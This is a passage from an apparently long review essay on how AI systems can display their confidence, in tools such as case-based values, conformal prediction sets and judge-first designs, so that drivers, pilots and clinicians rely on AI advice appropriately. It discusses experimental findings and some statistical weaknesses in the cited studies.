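Under the same model, the labels could have helped only a little here. Suppose a student has a sensitivity of 1.85 and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If she knows only that the system is right 75% of the time and chooses the best bias for that figure, she gets about 86% of missions right. With the labels and the best bias for each, she gets just under 88%, a gain so small that the researchers could easily have missed it.

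Tatasciore and colleagues had also expected labels and transparency to work well together, because a low-confidence label could prompt students to study the system's working when it was most likely to contain an error. They found no sign of this.

### What drivers look at

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tatasciore and colleagues recorded where people looked, but some driving researchers have. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. For one group, seven bars in the instrument panel showed how well the car could cope by itself. These drivers spent less time looking at the road than the others and could do other tasks for longer, yet they took over faster when they had to.

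Part of the time, then, the drivers relied on the display instead of watching the road. This did no harm in this test because the display also showed them when to look. But the bars can't change in response to an obstacle the car fails to sense, and a driver who has been watching the road less than usual is less likely to notice it herself.

In another simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, drivers who could see the car's uncertainty had better situation awareness before critical moments and took over more safely. Eye tracking showed that they changed where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But the visual display raised their workload and interfered with their other tasks, whereas the drivers with seven bars had been able to do more of their other tasks.

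Other studies suggest that drivers with uncertainty information understand their cars better. *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* (Heesen and Baumann, 2013) reports that this information gave drivers a better picture of how the system worked than conventional alarms did, and that drivers adjusted their trust. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) raises the concern that a driver who believes the car is infallible will misuse it, with severe consequences when it fails.

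Drivers probably gained this extra situation awareness by looking at the road, since the seven bars can't show hazards such as a lorry stopped ahead. The bars can give a driver a reason to look up.

### Doctors, doubtful images and short deadlines

Clinicians also become more careful when an AI shows low confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 healthcare professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images in each stage, first alone and then with an AI's diagnosis. In the next stage they also saw the AI's probability for each category, and in the last two stages the AI also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was correct about 81% of the time, and the researchers counted its confidence as high when its top probability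 was at least 90%.

Showing clinicians a low confidence value reduced their trust by 0.16 points on the rating scale and their agreement by 0.19 points, compared with showing a diagnosis without a probability. They also took longer. A high confidence value did not significantly change their trust, agreement or speed, although the paper's abstract states that it substantially increased trust.

The abstract also reports that high confidence led to overreliance and made diagnoses less accurate. The evidence is a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points (p = .020). The same analysis gives a fall of 8.7 points at low confidence (p = .675). It is strange that only the much smaller fall is significant, since both estimates come from the same people and the same statistical model. For both p-values to be right, the estimate at low confidence would have to be more than 30 times as uncertain as the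 one at high confidence.

If the two p-values have been swapped, accuracy fell on the low-confidence images, perhaps because those images were harder, and the study has no evidence of overreliance. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. The study is reasonable evidence that clinicians become more cautious when the AI shows low confidence, but poor evidence that high confidence makes them careless.

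Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested what happens when experts can see the evidence but have little time to study it. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one, but no confidence value. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

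On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In another 29, the AI's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. Some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary inconsistency, which the study can't rule out because no group judged the images twice without AI.

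There were 19 of these harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without it. The experts' average reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely. So having the tissue on the screen did not fully protect them. The experiment did not include a confidence value, which might have helped the experts decide which images deserved the full ten seconds, or might have made them rely on the AI even more.

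### Why the results conflict

Tatasciore and colleagues think that their labels helped less than the pilots' graph partly because of how often the low-confidence advice was right:

| | High-confidence advice right | Low-confidence advice right | Best response to low confidence without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and ice | 89% | 25% | Reject |
| Students and vehicles | 90% | 60% | Follow |

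If there are two options, a pilot who rejects advice that is right 25% of the time will be right 75% of the time, so she could improve her decisions by watching only the graph. The labels could help a student only if she combined them with her own evidence from the mission, because following the advice was the best policy at both confidence levels.

The pilots' improvement is therefore weak evidence that confidence supports a person's judgement, because a fixed rule could have produced much of it. Such a rule also works only if low-confidence advice is usually wrong. If a designer knew this about a system with two possible answers, they could reverse its low-confidence advice, and pilots would no longer need the rule.

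#### Workload and the cost of checking

A confidence value may be more useful to people who are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey on alarms with several levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high". People who were also doing another task did better with these than with two-level alarms. Bartlett and McCarley found no such benefit when people with no other task judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, using an aid that showed its certainty as a percentage or as a ratio such as 39:1. The students with the vehicles also had no other task.

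A hint about where to look is more useful to people who are also doing a second task, because they can't check everything. But confidence displays also take attention, as the drivers' higher workload showed. Fröhlich and colleagues mention a system that filled in forms on mobile phones and displayed how reliable its entries were. People who saw these indicators took slightly longer and made more errors than people who didn't.

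Transparency can reduce the work of checking an AI's answer. The students could compare the system's calculation with the conditions on the map, which seems to have helped them mainly to confirm correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation with nine additional people. Coloured bars showed how strongly each attribute pushed the AI towards predicting a high or low income. The bars did not change how much people relied on the AI, and accuracy was if anything slightly lower, though nine people are too few for a firm conclusion. The bars may not have helped because an income prediction can be wrong even when the AI has weighed every attribute sensibly, in which case the bars show no mistake.

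#### What the person has to add

The two groups also differed in how good their own judgement was. The students had practised on 20 missions without the system and got about 83% right, compared with the system's 75%. When a 60% label made them more doubtful, they could rely on their own better judgement, and they got about 82% of those missions right. The people who predicted incomes were not better than the AI at their task.

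Yet showing confidence did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment. The students apparently checked every mission anyway, so a label could add little. The people predicting incomes could not do better than the AI, however carefully they checked. Confidence displays should help most when a person can judge well but doesn't have time to judge everything. This is truer of a driver or a busy doctor than of most people in experiments.

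Many experiments also can't show whether a confidence value stops people looking, because participants have to look for themselves before they see the value. Zhang and colleagues, for example, made participants record their own prediction before they saw anything from the AI, and didn't let them submit it until ten seconds had passed. This design is good for measuring how advice changes people's minds.

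In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on an AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Attempts to improve people's reliance, through explanations and other means, worked in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and 20 had people decide in several steps. Only four showed people the advice and the problem together, as happens when a car advises a driver who hasn't yet looked at the road.

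## How can a confidence value be built so that a person can check it?

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to build a confidence value that users can examine instead of just accepting or ignoring it, and most of their 2020 paper is about how to do this. They ask for four properties:

- **Accurate:** the value is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong.
- **Predictable:** the value rises steadily as evidence for the advice grows, falls as evidence against it grows, and doesn't jump.
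- **Transparent:** users can understand the method of calculation fairly easily.
- **Explainable:** the system can give reasons for one particular value.

"Transparent" has a narrow meaning here. The students who chose between vehicles saw how the system had scored each one on a given mission, which van der Waa and colleagues would call an explanation. They judged the common ways of computing confidence as follows:

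| Method | Accurate | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy figures | no | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax scores | yes | no | no | no |
| Rescaled scores | yes | yes | no | no |
| Models that compute probabilities directly | yes | no | no | yes |
| Votes among models | yes | no | no | yes |

The table's "yes" for softmax's accuracy is generous, given how overconfident its scores can be. But the table does show why the researchers wanted a new method, since none of those listed has all four properties.

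### Counting similar cases

Their solution, the case-based method that the ship operators explained best, copies something people already do, which is to ask how things went last time in similar conditions. For each piece of advice, the system goes through four steps:

1. **Update.** It keeps a memory of past situations, each with the answer that proved right. The memory starts with training data and has a fixed size, so in the simplest version each new case replaces the oldest.
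2. **Select.** It picks the past cases most similar to the present one, for example the ten closest.
3. **Separate.** It puts the cases in which the present advice would have been right in one group and the rest in another.
4. **Compute.** It adds up the weight of each group, subtracts the opposing total from the supporting total, and divides by the sum of both.

With W₊ for the supporting weight and W₋ for the opposing weight, the value is

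C = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋).

Suppose the car advises self-driving and finds ten similar trips. Self-driving was the right choice on eight of them and the wrong one on two. If every trip has a weight of 1, the value is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6.

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the evidence is evenly split. For a confidence value C, the share of supporting cases is (C + 1) / 2, so 0.6 means 80% support. Many drivers would read it as 60%. The explanation that van der Waa and colleagues suggest makes this mistake more likely, because it begins "I am C(x) confident". Their earlier measure, *ICM* (2018), used a scale from 0 to 1 and would have given 0.8 here.

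Even the 80% is a rough figure. If the ten trips were a random sample of trips like today's, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 44% to 97%. Writing "eight of ten similar trips" is more honest than writing "80%" because it shows how little evidence there is.

The third step compares today's advice with the answer that proved right on each past trip, whatever the car advised at the time. So a driver could also mistake the two opposing trips for two errors by the car, even though it may have correctly told her to drive manually on both.

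### When the closest cases disagree

A plain count treats a trip in nearly identical conditions the same as one that only just made the top ten. The more refined versions give closer cases more weight. Suppose the two opposing trips are very similar to today's and have weights of 0.9 each, while the eight supporting trips are quite different and have weights of 0.1 each. The value is then

(0.8 − 1.8) / (0.8 + 1.8) = −0.38,

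which corresponds to 31% support. The same ten trips that favoured self-driving under the plain count now count against it.

The driver can check this if the display shows her the trips. Perhaps the two close ones took place in sleet after dark and the other eight on dry afternoons. If it is dark and sleeting now, she has good reason to take the two failures seriously. If the car has wrongly detected sleet because the windscreen is wet, she can see that the eight dry trips are the better comparison. She can judge whether the trips resemble the present one without understanding the formula, partly from things the car can't sense.

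She would find the weights much harder to check. In the 2018 version, a case at distance d has the weight exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to distances of about 0.46σ and 2.15σ. The most refined version in the 2020 paper sets σ to the average distance of the selected cases. With that σ, the same formula gives weights of about 0.97 and 0.49, and the value becomes +0.34. So a technical setting can reverse the sign without any change in the evidence. A driver who saw only −0.38 or +0.34 would not know this, but one who saw the ten trips could still judge for herself.

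### How good are the values?

Van der Waa and colleagues tested this most refined version on two tasks, diagnosing heart failure and recognising handwritten digits, with three kinds of model for each. It did about as well as the models' own confidence values, with a memory only about a tenth the size of the training data.

However, the test checked only the sign of the value. A value scored a point if it was zero or higher for right advice, or negative for wrong advice, so 0.01 counted as much as 0.99. This doesn't test calibration, and a display that always showed +1 would have scored 97% to 99%, because the three digit recognisers were right on that share of the test images.

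The same problem affects the result for ships. The researchers cite an earlier study in which the case-based value was 87% accurate for a network that predicts drift. The network in the 2018 paper was right about 97% of the time. If the two networks were about equally accurate, always showing high confidence would have been more accurate than the case-based value. A more useful test would look only at cases where the advice was wrong and count how often the value was low enough to warn the user.

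There is better evidence that the value is predictable. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues compared the case-based value with the confidence of a second model trained to predict when the first would be right. On simple artificial data, the second model's confidence was erratic far from the training cases, while the case-based value changed smoothly. The 2020 paper reports that when the researchers abruptly changed the data, updating the memory kept the confidence values almost as accurate as retraining a model after every case.

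To update its memory, though, the system has to find out what the right answer was. If a driver ignores the advice and drives manually, nobody learns whether the car would have coped. The memory would then fill up with trips on which drivers trusted the car. Those trips are probably easier, so the support for self-driving would look too strong.

The measure of similarity is the hardest part to choose. Straight-line distance between a few readings, such as rainfall, traffic and light, is easy to explain. It works badly for camera images, because two pictures of the same junction can differ in almost every pixel. A neural network can learn a better measure, but then users can't easily tell why two cases count as similar. Van der Waa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, and in 2018 they added that the measure should match how users think of similarity.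 With a learned measure, the system can still show the selected cases, so a driver could judge the resemblance by eye even if she couldn't follow the calculation.

People in the survey ranked an example of past failure low, so designers may also be tempted to leave out the failures. In the example above, this would remove the two trips that mattered most.

### Listing the answers still in play

A system that chooses among many answers can show all the plausible ones instead of attaching a number to the best. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, produces such lists, called prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method builds on an existing model instead of trying to solve the prediction problem from scratch. Van der Waa and colleagues consider it closely related to their own approach,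 because both work with any model and rely on measures of how unusual a case is.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions with the help of an AI. Suppose the designers want the AI to give the doctor a list of possible conditions that includes the true one for 90% of patients. They take 99 patients who have confirmed diagnoses and were not in the training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the true condition, so a high score means the AI was badly wrong. The designers sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every condition to which the AI gives a probability of at least 15%.

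With invented probabilities, two patients might get these lists:

| Patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma | All others | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4% | 1% | 2% | eczema |
| B | 52% | 27% | 16% | 5% | eczema, psoriasis, melanoma |

(No condition among "all others" reaches 15% alone.)

The coverage guarantee is that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the true condition, C(X) is the list for a patient with data X, and α is the error rate the designers accept, here 10%. The reason is simple. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

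#### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients sent clear photographs and 200 sent blurred ones. If the list includes the true condition for 760 of the first group and 140 of the second, coverage is 90% overall, but 95% for clear photographs and only 70% for blurred ones. A doctor looking at a blurred photograph should therefore not apply the 90% to that patient. Hullman and colleagues found researchers making the same mistake when describing such lists as "personalized". Designers cannot guarantee coverage for every individual without assumptions about how the data arise. They can guarantee it for chosen groups, such as patients with blurred photographs, but this takes more data.

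Rare conditions are a particular worry. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list. Her accuracy for each condition equals its coverage, which is how often the list includes that condition when it is the right answer. If the list usually omits a rare disease, even this expert will usually miss it. In the simulation, a different scoring rule improved the worst results and only slightly reduced the best ones.

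The list doesn't show which condition is most likely either, so Hullman and colleagues point out that there is no single best way to use it. Some people form their own opinion and check whether it is on the list. Others read the list first and look for signs that would separate the candidates. Clinicians have described using these lists to rule out dangerous conditions. But for someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome, theory recommends choosing the action whose worst result across the listed conditions is least bad. A doctor following this rule would probably send patient B to a specialist because melanoma is on her list.

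The doctor still shouldn't rule out melanoma just because it isn't on patient A's list, since one list in ten may omit the true condition. If patient A mentions by phone that the patch has doubled in size within a month, she has private information that the guarantee doesn't take into account.

A prediction set is of little use for the car, because with two possible answers it can only contain "on", "off", both or neither. Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers, as in diagnosis or essay marking. *Beyond the Score* (2025) uses them to give a range of possible marks for an essay.

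#### What people do with the lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set of answers, which was shorter when the model was more certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

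People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed options in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they got 59% right with conformal sets and 55% with fixed options. They weren't consistently faster. They also chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage suggested they should, which is a good sign that they understood it.

But the benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer. A person can then succeed by accepting that answer, so the improvement may come more from better reliance on the model than from better checking of its answers. The model's top answer alone was also right for 67% of the emotions, and it was more accurate than people using sets in two of the three tasks. Participants never saw the model's probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether a set is better than a single answer with a confidence value.

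Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 pictures each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants worked either without help or with one of three aids: the AI's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with confidence values, or a prediction set. Twelve of the 16 pictures had heavy artificial damage, such as blur, snow or frost, which the AI hadn't seen in training.

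On easy damaged pictures, the single answer worked best, with 90% correct compared with 80% for the sets. On hard ones, the order changed:

| Help with hard, damaged pictures | Correct when sets averaged 30 labels | Correct when sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer with confidence | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten with confidence | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

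The AI's top answer was almost always wrong on these pictures, and people who saw it did worse than people without any help. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the pictures, but participants had 91 labels to read, often failed to pick out the right one, and did no better than people working alone. The experiment also makes the sets look somewhat better than they are, because the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to damaged pictures. The sets reached the guaranteed coverage on the pictures the researchers selected, but the researchers found that coverage was often nearer 80% in other selections.

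People didn't seem to notice the advantage of the sets. When asked what they would pay for the same help again, they offered an average of $1.78 for a prediction set and $1.84 for the top ten. Preference is a poor guide to which display works, as it was with the ship operators who favoured a measure they understood less well.

Researchers are now adapting the sets to the people who use them. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes an algorithm whose sets improved people's accuracy more than standard conformal sets did. It also notes that in earlier studies, people saw a single set and then made a final decision. A doctor who could reply with what she has noticed and get a new set would have a better chance of correcting the AI.

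### Showing where the doubt comes from

A long list or a low value doesn't tell the driver why the car is uncertain. Suppose the car is 60% confident on three different trips. What she should do depends on the cause:

| Cause of the doubt | How the car might detect it | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| There is mud on the camera | Camera and radar disagree | Look at the road herself |
| The car has rarely met this kind of junction | No past case is close, or separately trained models disagree | Distrust the 60% and use her own experience |
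| A cyclist ahead may or may not turn | Very similar past cases ended differently | Leave more room, because a second look may not settle it |

Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from chance in the world *aleatoric*. A sensor fault can contribute to either. One common way to separate them is to train several models and compare their predictions. If ten models each give self-driving a 60% chance of success, the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. If six give it 95% and four give it 7.5%, the average is still 60%, but the models have learned different things about this junction, which suggests that the uncertainty is epistemic.

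The split can be calculated. If pᵢ is each model's probability and p̄ is their average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.24 in both cases. When all ten models agree, the variance is zero and all the uncertainty counts as chance. When they split six to four, the variance is about 0.18, so roughly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The method can fail when the models' training data has the same gap, since ten models trained on the same roads may all be confident about a junction that was missing from that data.

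The case-based value needs a similar addition, the total weight of the past trips. Because the formula divides by this total, ten trips that split eight to two give 0.6 whether each has a weight of 0.9 or 0.01. At 0.01, however, the car has found no trips that resemble the present one. The total weight is 9 for the first set and 0.1 for the second, and a display could turn a low total into a plain warning such as "no similar trips in snow". This only works if σ is fixed. If the system adjusts σ to the cases it has selected, even distant cases get substantial weights, so it has to report the distances themselves.

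Some doubt disappears when the system receives more information. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) tests a decision model for AI systems that do scientific work. The model's prediction sets were smaller, with similar coverage, when it used the state of the work as well as the question. A display that identified the missing information could show a person what to look up. Hullman and colleagues similarly expect that a doctor who sees real ambiguity may gather more evidence before deciding.

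The picture-labelling experiment suggests that a warning about unfamiliar cases could help, but it didn't test one. Zhang and colleagues think it might be better to withhold the AI's predictions for hard, unfamiliar pictures that need very large sets of labels. Withholding them for all hard, damaged pictures would have been a mistake, because people did much better with the 30-label sets than without help. The damage also affected the person's view as much as the AI's. By contrast, a driver can still see through a clean windscreen when there is mud on the car's camera. The researchers recommend testing cases like this, where only the AI's view gets worse.

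A driver should be most wary when a display attributes its doubt to chance. Two trips can produce identical sensor readings but end differently because one road had black ice that the sensors couldn't detect. The display would attribute the difference to chance, but a driver who sees ice on the road today knows that this trip will resemble the icy one.

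## When and in what form should confidence be shown?

A driver who has already seen ice on the road can weigh what she saw against the car's 90% confidence. If the number appears first, she may look less carefully or not at all. Designers therefore have to choose when to show the number, whether the driver has to ask for it, and what to show beside it.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

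One way to protect people's judgement is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think about it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. For each meal photograph, participants replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. One design showed the suggestion only after participants had answered, another only when they clicked a button, and a third after a 30-second wait. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of these added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure.

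Participants chose which ingredient to remove with these results:

| | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice after a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without an AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second pause.

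Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people's gains when the AI was wrong were mostly offset by losses when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. If these rough figures held in other settings, a forcing step would reduce the number of mistakes only when more than about 21% of the advice was wrong. For a driver who thinks following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, the step would be worthwhile when more than about 6% of the advice was wrong.

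Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their ratings of how much they would like to use the system often did not differ significantly (3.62 out of 5 with a forcing step and 3.78 without). The better evidence is that people who liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, forcing steps significantly improved the complete swap only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

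Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found similar protection among trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the odds were 0.82 times as high. That difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so judging first may well make correct answers less likely when the advice is good.

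Trying a problem alone first can also make people use an AI more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People got 33% right without help, 49% when they could consult ChatGPT immediately, and 67% when they could first try alone. The last group opened about twice as many ChatGPT answers per person as the group with immediate access. ChatGPT was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether trying first protects people from bad advice.

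Doctors did no better when they assessed cases before seeing a strong AI's assessment. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so doctors who judged cases independently had few AI errors to catch.

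In the trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis often repeated them. In a sample of these cases, the analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Designers can avoid this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the person's.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first seems most useful when the advice is often wrong or the person can see something the system can't. That may be the case for a driver on an unfamiliar road in bad weather, but it usually isn't on a clear motorway.

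### Advice always, on request or after a disagreement

A driver may not want to answer a question before every trip, so the car could instead show its advice only when she presses a button. In the meal experiment, a button did about as well as the other forcing steps. But people may not press it. In the puzzle experiment, people with immediate access to ChatGPT opened only 26 answers in 82 attempts, even though the answers were free and always right. A driver who has to press a button may never learn that the car is only 55% confident, so the car should show a warning like that without being asked.

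The car could also show its confidence and reasons only when its assessment differs from hers. Suppose she tells it that she would let it drive and is fairly sure. The car shows nothing if it is 90% confident, but it shows its confidence and reasons if it is only 60% confident or if she had chosen to drive manually.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and could change each one after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They disagreed with the AI 499 times and adopted its diagnosis in 79% of those cases, nearly always correctly. They also changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, and in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with their first answer. A system that accepted the first answer whenever the AI agreed would have prevented those 33 errors, along with at most five changes from a wrong diagnosis to a correct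 one.

Silence has drawbacks too. The driver will soon learn that silence means the car agrees, which may make her more certain even when both have made the same mistake. She also has to state her view first, unless the system guesses it. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that estimated how likely the person was to be right and adapted its display accordingly. Some users doubted the estimate, and Ma and colleagues worry that steering people like this could compromise their autonomy.

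### Calibrating people's confidence in themselves

Comparing a person's confidence with an AI's helps only if the person's confidence means something. Ma and colleagues tested three ways to improve it with 241 people, who predicted incomes from short profiles without an AI. They compared each method with no training:

| Method | What people did | Better calibrated? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
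| Think the opposite | Named details that pointed to the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Yes | Greater mental effort |
| Bet | Staked up to ten coins on each answer | No significant improvement | Needs a suitable reward |
| Feedback | Practised on 20 cases and saw where they had been too sure or not sure enough | Yes | Extra time, and cases with known answers |

All three methods made people more accurate, perhaps because they thought harder. People without training were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the "opposite" and "feedback" groups did.

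Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback method with 117 people who also received an AI's advice and its confidence. People with training rejected right advice less often, but followed wrong advice about as often as people without it. Their final accuracy rose above the AI's 75%, but the untrained group's did not. However, the trained group were already getting 78% right before they saw the advice, and they had practised on 20 extra cases with answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the task.

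Training also made people more likely to choose the AI's answer when it was more confident than they were, and their own when it was less confident. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, but increased them when the AI was confident but wrong or unsure but right. Even a well-calibrated car will be confident but wrong on some trips, so a driver also needs to know what kinds of things it tends to miss.

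Showing the two confidence levels together is simpler than training. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tried this with 18 people choosing meals for diabetes management, and the participants' accuracy improved significantly. Groups of the same size that answered reflective questions or gave feedback did not improve significantly. The paper reports a separate significance test for each group, so it doesn't establish that one method works better than another.

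### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

All these designs tell the person what the AI would do. The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 that this is often the wrong starting point, because people then have to accept or reject one answer when they would normally compare several. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses the options to consider and the system gives evidence for and against each, without recommending any.

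Such evidence can have numbers attached. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how common it is when self-driving works, divided by how common it is when self-driving fails. Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. A car's 90% might break down like this:

| Evidence | Effect on the odds that self-driving works |
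|---|---|
| Motorway trips in general | 3 to 1 |
| Dry road | × 4 |
| Light traffic | × 1.5 |
| Worn lane markings | × 0.5 |
| Together | 9 to 1, or 90% |

If the driver knows that a crew repainted the markings yesterday, she can remove that row, and the odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%. She couldn't make that correction if she saw only the 90%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if each piece of evidence adds separate information. If dry roads usually have light traffic, for example, the table may count part of the same advantage twice.

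In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested weights of evidence with people who judged house prices. People made more accurate decisions with these weights than with recommendations and relied less on the AI, but they underrelied slightly more. In three nutrition experiments published in 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that every form of AI help they tested improved people's choices, but people learned about nutrition only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. The learning result supports Miller's position if people need to keep their skills.

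Withholding the recommendation also has a drawback, because people have to weigh the evidence themselves, and the radiologists described earlier did that badly even when they were given a probability. Everett and colleagues chose a compromise. After the doctor and the AI had each given an opinion, the system listed both sets of diagnoses together, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. The doctors did well, but the researchers didn't test the system without this list, so we don't know how much the list contributed.

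Whether reasons work better than numbers seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from a law school entrance test, with an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also saw its probability for every option got 47%. With a written explanation from a language model, people got 72.5% right and caught nearly half of the AI's errors.

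On visual puzzles, showing explanations or probabilities was not significantly better than showing only the AI's answer. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. This is likely because a verbal account of a pattern is harder to check than a logical argument, where a reader can check each step against the question.

### Numbers, words and frequencies

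A car could express the same estimate as "90%", "highly confident" or "90 out of 100 trips like this one". Words are quick to read, but people interpret them differently. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of climate reports tended to read "very likely" as a lower probability than its official definition, above 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. If a car uses only two labels, the cutoff between them can't suit both a driver whose threshold is 80% and one whose threshold is 99%.

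A percentage can be compared with either threshold, but people can't tell from the number alone what it is a percentage of. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities about a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or in 30% of the area. A frequency can prevent this confusion if it is given with what is being counted, as in "On 90 of 100 trips like this one, the car needed no help." This takes longer to read, and the manufacturer still has to explain what counts as a similar trip.

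Clearer formats don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In the experiments described earlier, neither verbal labels nor frequencies improved accuracy overall. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people rated the probability display as the clearest, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

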